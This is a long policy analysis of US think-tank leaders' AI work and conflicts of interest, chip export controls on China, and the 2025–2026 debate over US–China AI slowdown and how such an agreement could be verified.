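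At CSET, Toner succeeded Dewey Murdick as interim director on September 2, 2025. She still held the interim post when she testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee in April 2026, and she became permanent director in June. CSET now concentrates on AI, advanced computing and biotechnology. Toner previously ran its multimillion-dollar program of technical grants, and she is a former employee of CSET's main funder.

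Mehta's agenda at CSIS is wider than Gregory Allen's work on chips. CSIS (2025) said the Wadhwani center would study data centers, frontier models, AI's effects on jobs, and how to govern the technology amid global competition. Allen stayed for some months after Mehta arrived, then left in April 2026 to found Decision Tree Research. In CSIS's *The Next Chapter of the AI Policy Podcast*, he handed Mehta the show he had started.

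Three other CSIS groups work on related subjects. Emily Harding directs the Intelligence, National Security, and Technology Program, according to CSIS's *Staff and Experts*. Matt Pearl was directing the Strategic Technologies Program in 2025. It covers telecommunications, cybersecurity and other technologies with security uses. The Futures Lab builds war games and tests how AI might help military planners. Benjamin Jensen, who also taught Marine Corps officers, was its director in 2025.

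The CNAS technology program studies AI, biotechnology, quantum computing and digital networks, mainly as areas of competition with China. Paul Scharre, who started the center's AI work, is now its executive vice president. CNAS hired three more AI researchers in December 2025 and, on November 10, 2026, opened an AI Policy Lab, which it called a major expansion. The program's many part-time fellows include Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, where Allen later worked. Another is Michael Sellitto, whom CNAS's *Technology & National Security* lists as Anthropic's head of global affairs.

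Carnegie's program covers AI, biotechnology, cybersecurity and the spread of information online. Its scholars write about topics such as Chinese AI policy and the political economy of AI, and it also hosts private talks between rivals. Bateman wrote a book-length report in 2022 on how far the United States should separate its technology from China's. Avril Haines became president of Carnegie on September 28, 2026. She had been President Biden's director of national intelligence and, before that, deputy director of the CIA (Carnegie Endowment, 2026).

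Chris Meserole left Brookings in 2023 to become the first executive director of the Frontier Model Forum, a safety group that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had founded. By 2025 Elham Tabassi was directing the Brookings AI initiative. At the National Institute of Standards and Technology, Tabassi had led work on the federal government's voluntary framework for managing AI risk.

The Atlantic Council divides its AI work among three groups. The GeoTech Center studies how new technologies change relations between countries. The Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) uses public data to expose disinformation and influence campaigns. The Cyber Statecraft Initiative, which Trey Herr led in 2025, works on the security of software and cloud computing. Graham Brookie, who had worked on President Obama's National Security Council staff, led all the technology programs that year.

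Hudson is more conservative, and much of its AI work is about how to fight. Bryan Clark, a former Navy submariner, was running its Center for Defense Concepts and Technology in 2025. The center studies how autonomous systems could help American forces decide faster and become harder to predict. Bill Drexel, who had co-written a CNAS report on AI catastrophes, moved to Hudson that year.

The Council on Foreign Relations, a membership organization that publishes *Foreign Affairs*, spreads its AI work among several fellows. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, set out priorities for the White House's new AI task force in October 2026 (Daws, 2026, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*). Kat Duffy, who works on digital policy, joined Shanahan on a panel about AI governance a month earlier (Hendrix, 2026, *AI Governance Reaches Crisis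 Point Ahead of Trump-Xi Summit*).

Two smaller organizations focus on technology and economic growth. Alec Stapp and Caleb Watney founded the Institute for Progress in 2022 to find policies that speed up science and innovation, and Open Philanthropy has helped fund it. Tim Fist, who was running the institute's emerging technology work in 2025, came from CNAS and is still an adjunct there. The Foundation for American Innovation, formerly the Lincoln Network, tries to connect technologists with conservative politicians. The economist Samuel Hammond led much of its AI work in 2025.

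### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

The heads of RAND, CNAS and Carnegie have all served on the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which selects some of Anthropic's directors. Anthropic set up the Trust in 2023 and gave it a special class of shares that lets the trustees elect and remove directors. The number they can elect was to grow in stages from one to a majority of the board. The trustees also advise the board and management on the benefits and risks of advanced AI. According to Anthropic (2026), the directors they had chosen by January 2026 included Jay Kreps, a software executive, and Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix.

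The trustees' powers are real but indirect, since they do not run Anthropic or decide when it releases a model. A large enough majority of shareholders can also change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with Anthropic, and no trustee may have a financial stake in the company.

Matheny was already president of RAND when he became one of the first five trustees. He left the Trust in December 2023 to avoid possible conflicts of interest with RAND's policy work. Richard Fontaine joined in June 2025 and remained chief executive of CNAS. He had worked at the National Security Council, the State Department and in Congress, and had spent four years on the Defense Policy Board, which advises the Pentagon. Anthropic said his experience would help the Trust deal with AI's growing importance to national security.

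Mariano-Florentino "Tino" Cuéllar joined on January 21, 2026. Six days earlier, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) had announced that he would step down as its president in July and return to Stanford University, so he remained Carnegie's president for about six months after joining. Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, had also co-led a group that advised California on governing frontier models. At the time, he also chaired the board of the Hewlett Foundation, which had funded Georgetown's program on AI and cybersecurity.

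The ban on financial stakes keeps trustees from profiting when a think tank's report helps Anthropic, but it doesn't remove every conflict. A trustee shares responsibility for the company's success, hears its executives' side of disputes, and may hesitate to let colleagues publish something that embarrasses it. CNAS studies chip controls and the Pentagon's use of AI, both of which matter a great deal to Anthropic's business.

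Matheny's resignation is awkward for the other two because he, like them, had no financial stake and still thought it better to leave. RAND had special reasons for caution, given its government contracts and the criticism of its funding. But Fontaine's position at CNAS raises the same basic question, and unlike Matheny, he has not resigned.

### Careers across think tanks, the White House and companies

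Tarun Chhabra is the clearest example of someone who moved from research to government to a company. After Brookings and CSET, he joined Biden's National Security Council staff, where he rose to deputy assistant to the president and coordinator for technology and national security, according to The Daily Beast. In 2025 he joined Anthropic, where he leads national security policy, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic backers gave $174M to Democrats*.

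Chhabra helped create the chip controls as an official, and his new employer, Anthropic, has publicly supported strict controls. He may have held the same opinion throughout. But officials who hear from him now are hearing from a company that gains commercially when its Chinese competitors have fewer chips.

Ben Buchanan took a similar path, from CSET to the White House, and then became an adviser to Anthropic. Georgetown University kept paying his salary and benefits while he was in government, and the federal government reimbursed it every month, according to documents obtained by the Washington Examiner. The newspaper described the arrangement as part of Open Philanthropy's influence on policy. The reimbursements weaken that argument somewhat because taxpayers covered the cost, though Buchanan kept his position at a university that Open Philanthropy was funding.

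Dean Ball was a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group at George Mason University, and wrote a popular newsletter that was skeptical of heavy AI regulation. In April 2025 he joined the Trump White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy, where he helped draft the AI Action Plan that the administration published in July. He left in August and became a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation.

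Before joining CSIS, Mehta worked on technology policy at the Office of Management and Budget, the National Economic Council and the Federal Communications Commission. He then oversaw domestic policy at OpenAI when it launched ChatGPT, and later led policy on responsible AI at Google. He therefore knows how companies prepare for regulation, which few academics do. He also leads research on rules that would apply to OpenAI and Google.

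Nathaniel Fick was chief executive of CNAS from 2009 to 2012, ran a cybersecurity company, and in 2022 became the first US ambassador for cyberspace and digital policy. He returned to CNAS in February 2026 as a distinguished senior fellow in its technology program (CNAS, 2026).

### Where federal chief AI officers go

A few well-known careers can give a misleading picture, and broader evidence is scarce. Brookings' *Where do chief AI officers go after federal service?* comes closest. It studied 27 former federal chief AI officers and found that the job mostly reinforced their existing careers and seldom changed their direction.

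Biden's 2023 executive order first required federal agencies to appoint chief AI officers. Trump revoked the order but kept the position. These officers coordinate their agency's use of AI, encourage new uses and manage the risks, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Who's in Charge of AI and SI at Top Federal Agencies*. They mostly do management work, which includes finding out which systems the agency uses, helping it buy better ones and making sure it follows the rules. Chhabra and Buchanan made policy at the White House for the whole government and for private companies. A company that wants to influence export controls would have much more reason to hire one of them than an official who managed software at a single department.

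The study tracks people leaving agency jobs, so it is only indirect evidence about think tanks. It doesn't measure how often think-tank researchers enter government or what they argue when they leave. If they followed the same pattern, most would return to research, as Ball did, though Chhabra did not.

In another Brookings study, *From governance to execution in federal AI policy*, Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026) compare 17 Biden-era members of the council that coordinates these officers with nine members under Trump. They report that 89 percent of the Trump members came from another government job, against 19 percent of the Biden members. They suggest that Biden's council was meant to bring in ideas, while Trump's was meant to put AI to use.

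The gap may be smaller than it looks because Denford and colleagues classified the Biden members by the job they held before joining the council but the Trump members by their current job, which would tend to be in government. Nine people is also a very small group, and one of them is Secretary of State Marco Rubio, who was almost certainly not chosen for his experience with AI.

### The conflict-of-interest objection and the safeguards

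Critics on the left and the right object to the revolving door, the movement of people between government and the organizations that advise or lobby it. The Revolving Door Project, a progressive watchdog group, has counted 98 former senior Biden officials who went to companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Amazon. It worries that many of them will hold power again in a future Democratic administration. Dardari (2026) argues in *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* that such hiring helps the industry get weak regulation and lucrative contracts.

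The group concedes that some of these officials may have planned to stay in government until the Trump administration pushed them out. Its count also covers the whole AI industry and executive branch, so it shows how common the practice is but not that any particular think tank changed its advice.

Conservatives have concentrated their complaints on Anthropic. Varnham O'Regan reported in *As Tech Leaders Flatter Trump, Anthropic Takes a Cooler Approach* that the company's hiring of former Biden staff in early 2025 annoyed Trump officials who worked on AI. By June Anthropic was close to hiring a Republican to run its government relations, but the complaints continued. In March 2026 David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, endorsed the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen's claim that the Biden administration had tried to take control of AI. According to the conservative advocacy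 group MRC Free Speech America (2026), Sacks added that Biden's AI staff had gone to work for Anthropic as soon as they left office.

Dardari expects the people who change jobs to weaken regulation, while Sacks and Andreessen accuse much the same people of wanting too much of it. Both could be partly right, since a company may favor rules that burden its competitors more than itself. But a list of job changes can't show who influenced whom, or whether the companies just hired people who already agreed with them.

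The institutions cite several safeguards. Carnegie takes no positions of its own, and its technology program says in *Technology and International Affairs* that more than 100 years of independence protect it from capture by industry and government. That claim has some basis, because the institution began with a large gift from Andrew Carnegie in 1910 and has an endowment to draw on. But it is a bold claim for an institution whose president sat on an AI company's trust for half of 2026. Brookings says that it has diverse funders and that each publication represents only its authors' views.

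RAND relies partly on having leaders from both parties to avoid becoming partisan. RAND's *Leadership* lists among its trustees Matthew Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, and Janet Napolitano, Obama's secretary of homeland security. Michael Lynton, chairman of the social media company Snap, is also a trustee. A mixed board makes it harder for RAND to become partisan, but it does little to counter views that both parties' security officials share, such as the belief that the United States must stay ahead of China.

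Most of these safeguards protect individual researchers from being told what to write. They have less effect on which subjects a program takes up, whom it hires and who has access to its president. Publishing each leader's company roles next to the research they affect would help readers judge for themselves. It would also help to have a rule that keeps a president with a role at an AI company out of decisions about research on that company.

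The government can also use its ties to think tanks as leverage, because a think tank that depends on access to officials has a reason to avoid offending them. In 2026 the Pentagon announced that it would limit its institutional links with several Washington think tanks, including CNAS, according to *Center for a New American Security*, a profile by the conservative monitoring project InfluenceWatch.

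## How the leaders weigh competition with China against catastrophic risk, 2025 to 2026

### Selling the H200

In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China, provided the US government received a quarter of the proceeds. The administration had blocked sales of the weaker H20 in April and allowed them again in July.

The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the government planned to collect its share as a 25 percent tariff when the chips, made in Taiwan, passed through the United States for testing. Under a January 2026 Commerce Department rule, officials would judge applications case by case instead of presuming refusal, and Nvidia could ship China no more than half as much as it sold to American customers.

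The H200 does about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, roughly 6.7 times as many as the H20. Its speed score of roughly 15,800 is more than three times the limit in the 2022 rules. Its memory is only about a fifth faster than the H20's, so Chinese companies would gain most in training new models.

In the Council on Foreign Relations' 2026 podcast episode *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*, two of the council's fellows argued over whether chip export controls work. Chris McGuire defended the controls, which he had helped make in the National Security Council directorate that Tarun Chhabra once led. He argued that the best models need more chips every year, so a shortage hurts China more as time passes. DeepSeek's success in early 2025 did not disprove this, because a company could then still build a good model with relatively few chips. Chinese companies complain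 that they lack computing power. McGuire saw no benefit in selling H200s to China while American companies were also short of chips, and thought the sales might add about as much computing power each year as China could make at home.

Sebastian Mallaby had supported the controls in the *Washington Post* but had doubts by 2026. He said that if Chinese models are only three to six months behind, how quickly each country puts AI to use may matter more. When he asked about enforcement, McGuire acknowledged that Chinese companies could legally train models on chips rented from American cloud providers. Mallaby asked whether that loophole was bigger than the part of the policy that worked, and McGuire said it probably was at this point.

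McGuire conceded that the controls leak, but he still thought that a lead of 18 to 24 months would outweigh any Chinese advantage in adoption. The Institute for Progress has tried to quantify whether Washington could get a lead that long. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues estimate that the United States and its allies can produce 50 to 100 times as much AI computing power as China, but that American companies have access to only about ten times as much as Chinese ones. They blame the smaller lead in access on approved sales of chips such as the H200, smuggling, weak enforcement at foreign chip factories, and cloud rental. They call Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 the best Chinese model, and the White House has said that Moonshot trained it on advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand that the company reached through the cloud.

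Fist and colleagues put the American lead over China at about eight months and think better policy could extend it to more than two years. They expect about seven months from stopping distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, and "several months" from tighter chip controls. That looks optimistic, because the chip controls would have to add at least nine months to reach two years. The seven-month figure is also an industry estimate, from companies that want the government to stop distillation.

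Distillation matters to the chip debate because a company that can learn from the answers of a rival's model needs less computing power to catch up. Helen Toner testified about distillation to the Senate Judiciary Committee in April 2026. The same month, Brookings scholar Chan (2026) presented *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* to a House committee at a hearing on Chinese efforts to steal America's AI edge.

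The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* calls Washington's think tanks "uncritical supporters" of policies against China's AI industry. That is too sweeping, since CSIS has published attacks on the chip controls and the Council on Foreign Relations broadcast the argument between McGuire and Mallaby. The article also traces the idea of controlling AI through chips partly to people worried about AI alignment, which fits the careers of Jason Matheny and several of his CSET colleagues.

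Still, support for strict controls is common. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (August 2026) recommends that American technology not aid China's AI development at all, which is hard to reconcile with selling H200s. Gregory Allen's 2024 argument also supports strict controls, since selling China better chips would help its AI companies without making its chipmakers give up.

### Is it a race?

Paul Scharre has described the contest with China as a competition in adoption, won by the country that makes better use of AI. He notes that AI makes up only about 1 percent of the Pentagon's budget. If he is right, a few months' lead in the best model matters less than it seems, because an army that buys AI slowly will waste it. This doesn't justify selling chips to China, because running models for millions of soldiers and office workers takes a lot of computing power, so a shortage of chips slows adoption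 as well as research.

Scharre also wants the militaries to agree on circuit breakers, limits that would stop autonomous systems from escalating a fight before people could step in. These limits are meant to prevent the "flash war" he has warned about since 2018, and they depend on rivals cooperating. The faster, less predictable forces that Bryan Clark's center at Hudson studies would help win a battle but could make an accidental battle harder to stop.

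Some Brookings scholars doubt that "race" is the right word. In the New York Times podcast episode *China's Not the Problem. We Are*, Kyle Chan says the term fits badly because the United States and China want different things from AI. CNAS's August report considered four interpretations of China's behavior and concluded that Beijing's approach to artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a messy mix of all four. AGI is becoming a higher priority for the Chinese government, but it does not guide Chinese developers the way it guides Silicon Valley, and perhaps it never will.

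In an Atlantic Council commentary on the Trump administration's 2025 AI plan, Trey Herr wrote that without knowing where the race is going, it will be hard to say when the United States has won, or whether winning was worth it. At RAND, Jackson (2026) treats the competition as five separate events in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*. He argues that a country's gains from AI depend on what remains after subtracting the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption. A country could therefore have the best models and still benefit less than its rivals.

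Other people at these institutions see a sharper conflict. Graham Brookie wrote in the Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines* that China talks about collaboration but ultimately wants to replace the current international order with one centered on state control. The Special Competitive Studies Project has kept the national commission's goal of staying ahead of China, but in March 2025 its chair, Eric Schmidt, co-wrote a paper warning against a crash program to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost everything. He and his co-authors argued that China would probably sabotage such a program rather than let the United States finish it.

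Transformer argues that the idea of a race is itself harmful because it crowds out other policies and makes cooperation harder. Chinese experts also appear to share some of the worries that would make cooperation useful. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, wrote in August 2024 that concern about severe AI risks had spread quickly among China's scientists and policy elite. The Communist Party had called for a system to oversee AI safety the month before. But the events of September 2026 made clear that this concern doesn't mean China's government will accept limits proposed in San Francisco.

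### The calls to slow down

On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier." The Next Web reported that 1,134 people signed at first and described the letter as asking Washington for a way to slow AI. Willison later counted 1,324 signers. They included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Pacing means deliberately slowing the development of frontier models, usually by agreement. The signers were most worried about AI that automates AI research, because each model could then help build a better one faster than people could check it.

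The letter asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a slowdown. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, Nolan (2026) stresses that the signers wanted those tools in case a slowdown became necessary, a more cautious position than some headlines suggested. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had already gone further, proposing that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt dangerous advances while keeping today's safe uses. So had the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which called in early July for a "verified slowdown" between the two countries, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). It wanted the path to superintelligence to take perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

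On September 12 Amodei published an essay saying that the leading companies must slow down and the United States and China should agree on a "speed limit." Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI expressed support within hours or days. Forlini (2026), in *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*, reports that both governments reacted negatively. Trump wrote that the only guardrail the country needed was a strong and smart president. China's foreign ministry called the American debate "fear-mongering."

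Amodei also repeated that the United States should not sell China advanced chips. To many people in China, this made the proposal look like a way to lock in an American lead. In *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026), Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, accused the executives of trying to keep their hold on the market and pointed out that their companies were still buying computing power and preparing to sell shares. The newspaper has its own reasons to make that accusation, but its points about the companies are fair.

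Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who led the talks with China, emphasized competition more than risk. He had warned a few days earlier that "nothing else would matter" if China won, according to Gonzalez (2026), in *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*, report that the administration flatly rejected calls to pace development but that Bessent was open to discussing "shared risks" with Beijing.

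### How the think tanks responded

Few experts expected the United States and China to agree to slow down AI. The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) also warns, in the rest of its title, against counting the two leaders out. At the Council on Foreign Relations, Martin thought AI companies' competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely (*Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*). Elham Tabassi and Chan discussed whether fear of runaway AI was distracting people from more immediate dangers in Brookings' *Can we slow down AI without losing to China?* (2026).

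The September exchange doesn't really test the old argument that the United States can't slow down because China never would, though Beijing's refusal seemed to settle it. China turned down a proposal that came from American companies, that the American president had also rejected, and whose best-known author wanted to keep chips from China. Alvin Wang Graylin of the Asia Society rejects the argument in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*.

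CNAS's August report came out before Amodei's essay and takes a middle position. It says Washington will have to manage rivalry and coordination together because neither will go away. It therefore recommends diplomatic channels with China on AI, but also rehearsing how the United States might stop China from developing AGI and preparing to steal the technology if China gets it first. These recommendations are awkward to combine, because a Chinese official who read all of them might reasonably doubt the offer to talk.

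The Institute for Progress gave the most detailed reply to the July letter in *Should we pace AI self-improvement*, by Tim Fist and Saif Khan. Khan is a former CSET researcher who worked on chip policy in the Biden administration. In the paper and the list of recommendations that followed, the institute supports preparing to slow down but is unsure whether the benefits would outweigh the harm. Under its version of pacing, the government would define thresholds at which automated research becomes too dangerous. A company that crossed one would have reasons to move people and chips toward safety work or toward spreading existing AI.

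Most of the institute's 23 recommendations would be useful even if no one slowed AI development. It wants at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main office for testing models, and laws requiring companies to report dangerous incidents. Its proposals on what companies should disclose draw on CSET's findings.

In an April 2025 essay, Toner argued that trying to permanently stop dangerous AI capabilities from spreading would fail. She wrote that society should instead prepare during the "adaptation buffer," the time between a capability's first appearance in a frontier model and its arrival in models that anyone can get. Fist and colleagues made a similar calculation for hacking. They expected Chinese organizations to have models as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos by the end of 2026, which left about four months to fix vulnerable software.

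### RAND's "Day After AGI" games

RAND has run exercises to find out how officials would behave if AGI seemed to arrive. They simulate a meeting of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the group of cabinet-level officials that advises the president on security, according to a RAND report on their design. In the scenario that bears most directly on China, Beijing announces a $200 billion program to build AGI within twelve months, while an American company claims that it has already built it and asks Washington for help. Girven, who works on the project, says RAND ran this scenario six times.

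The players' advice depended on how much time they thought they had, which depended on what they took "AGI" to mean. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, found that players who believed the first country to get AGI would have a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's normal procedures. So officials who disagree about the value of getting AGI first can disagree about nearly everything else, even when they have the same intelligence.

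A larger set of 26 games, held between April 2025 and May 2026, dealt with economic disruption at home. The players came from government, business and civil society. Sytsma (2026) reports in *Infinite Potential* that players in nearly every game feared AGI could displace whole categories of workers faster than existing safety nets could handle. RAND concludes that the disruption could outpace every tool the government now has.

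The games are evidence of how people reason under pressure, but they can't show what AGI would do, and their scenarios assume that it arrives suddenly. Still, if RAND is right about the government's tools, the United States would have a reason to want more time even without competition from China.

### When does rivalry rule out a slowdown?

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two rivals can race or slow down. Each gets its best outcome by racing while the other slows, and its worst by slowing alone. Both would rather slow together than race together, but each does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race. In a RAND model of the race to AGI, incentives similarly favor speed until the countries have ways to coordinate based on a shared understanding of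 the risks.

The government could solve this problem among American companies by making rules that bind all of them, but those rules would not bind China. Rivalry with China still leaves room for a short American slowdown, though a long one would need China's agreement. If the United States has an eight-month lead and moves at half speed while China continues as before, the lead lasts 16 months. It might last longer, because Chinese companies that learn from American models would have less to copy. With Mallaby's figure of three to six months, the same slowdown would use up the lead in six to twelve months.

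Fear of catastrophe can also change the payoffs. If a country thinks it might lose control of an AI it built in a hurry, it may see racing alone as worse than slowing down together, and T falls below C. Each side would then prefer to slow down as long as it trusted the other to do the same. The obstacle would be distrust, which verification could reduce.

Verification can help even when cheating is tempting. Suppose a country that secretly breaks an agreement gets caught with probability p, and its rival then starts racing too. If cheating is worth T when the country wins the race undetected and R when both countries race, its average value is (1 − p)T + pR. Keeping the agreement is worth C, so the agreement holds if p is greater than (T − C)/(T − R). With made-up values of 10 for T, 8 for C and 4 for R, inspectors need to catch a cheater more than a third of the time. If winning the race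 is worth 30 instead, they need to catch one about 85 percent of the time.

This is why the argument over the word "race" matters to the argument over pacing. Someone who agrees with Bessent that a Chinese victory would make everything else irrelevant will want nearly perfect inspection, and will probably never get it. CNAS said in its August report that building AGI would not automatically make a country dominant, since it would still have to turn the technology into wealth and power at a reasonable cost. If so, a country would gain less by cheating, and weaker inspection could be enough. The formula makes the optimistic assumption that the rival detects cheating early enough to catch up. If AI research speeds itself up, a few months' delay could be too long.

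No such inspection system exists yet, but Fist and colleagues describe several possible parts. Chips could report securely on the code they run, inspectors could recompute samples of a data center's work, and power meters could help show whether it was training a model or just answering users' questions. None of this is mature, and by some optimistic estimates barely 50 people in the world work on it. The institute proposes a contest in which teams get small clusters of chips, sign mock agreements and win prizes for cheating without getting caught.

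Meters also can't monitor undeclared data centers. The institute would leave those to intelligence agencies, which would use satellite images, intercepted communications and records of chip sales. Smuggling would make their work harder, so tracking chips would serve arms control as well as competition. The institute also wants a larger American lead, to gain time and bargaining power, but China would have less reason to accept an agreement that froze a larger lead in place.

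The two governments have agreed on much less. At the White House in September, Trump and Xi Jinping approved a system for alerting each other to serious AI incidents. In a speech on November 10, Bessent said the countries also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in control (ChinaTechNews, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The dialogue includes no commitment to slow down (ChinaTechNews, *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026). An alert system depends on each side reporting its own accidents, so it would do little to detect cheating. But shared testing methods could help the two governments agree on which models are dangerous, which they would need to do before writing any limit worth verifying.
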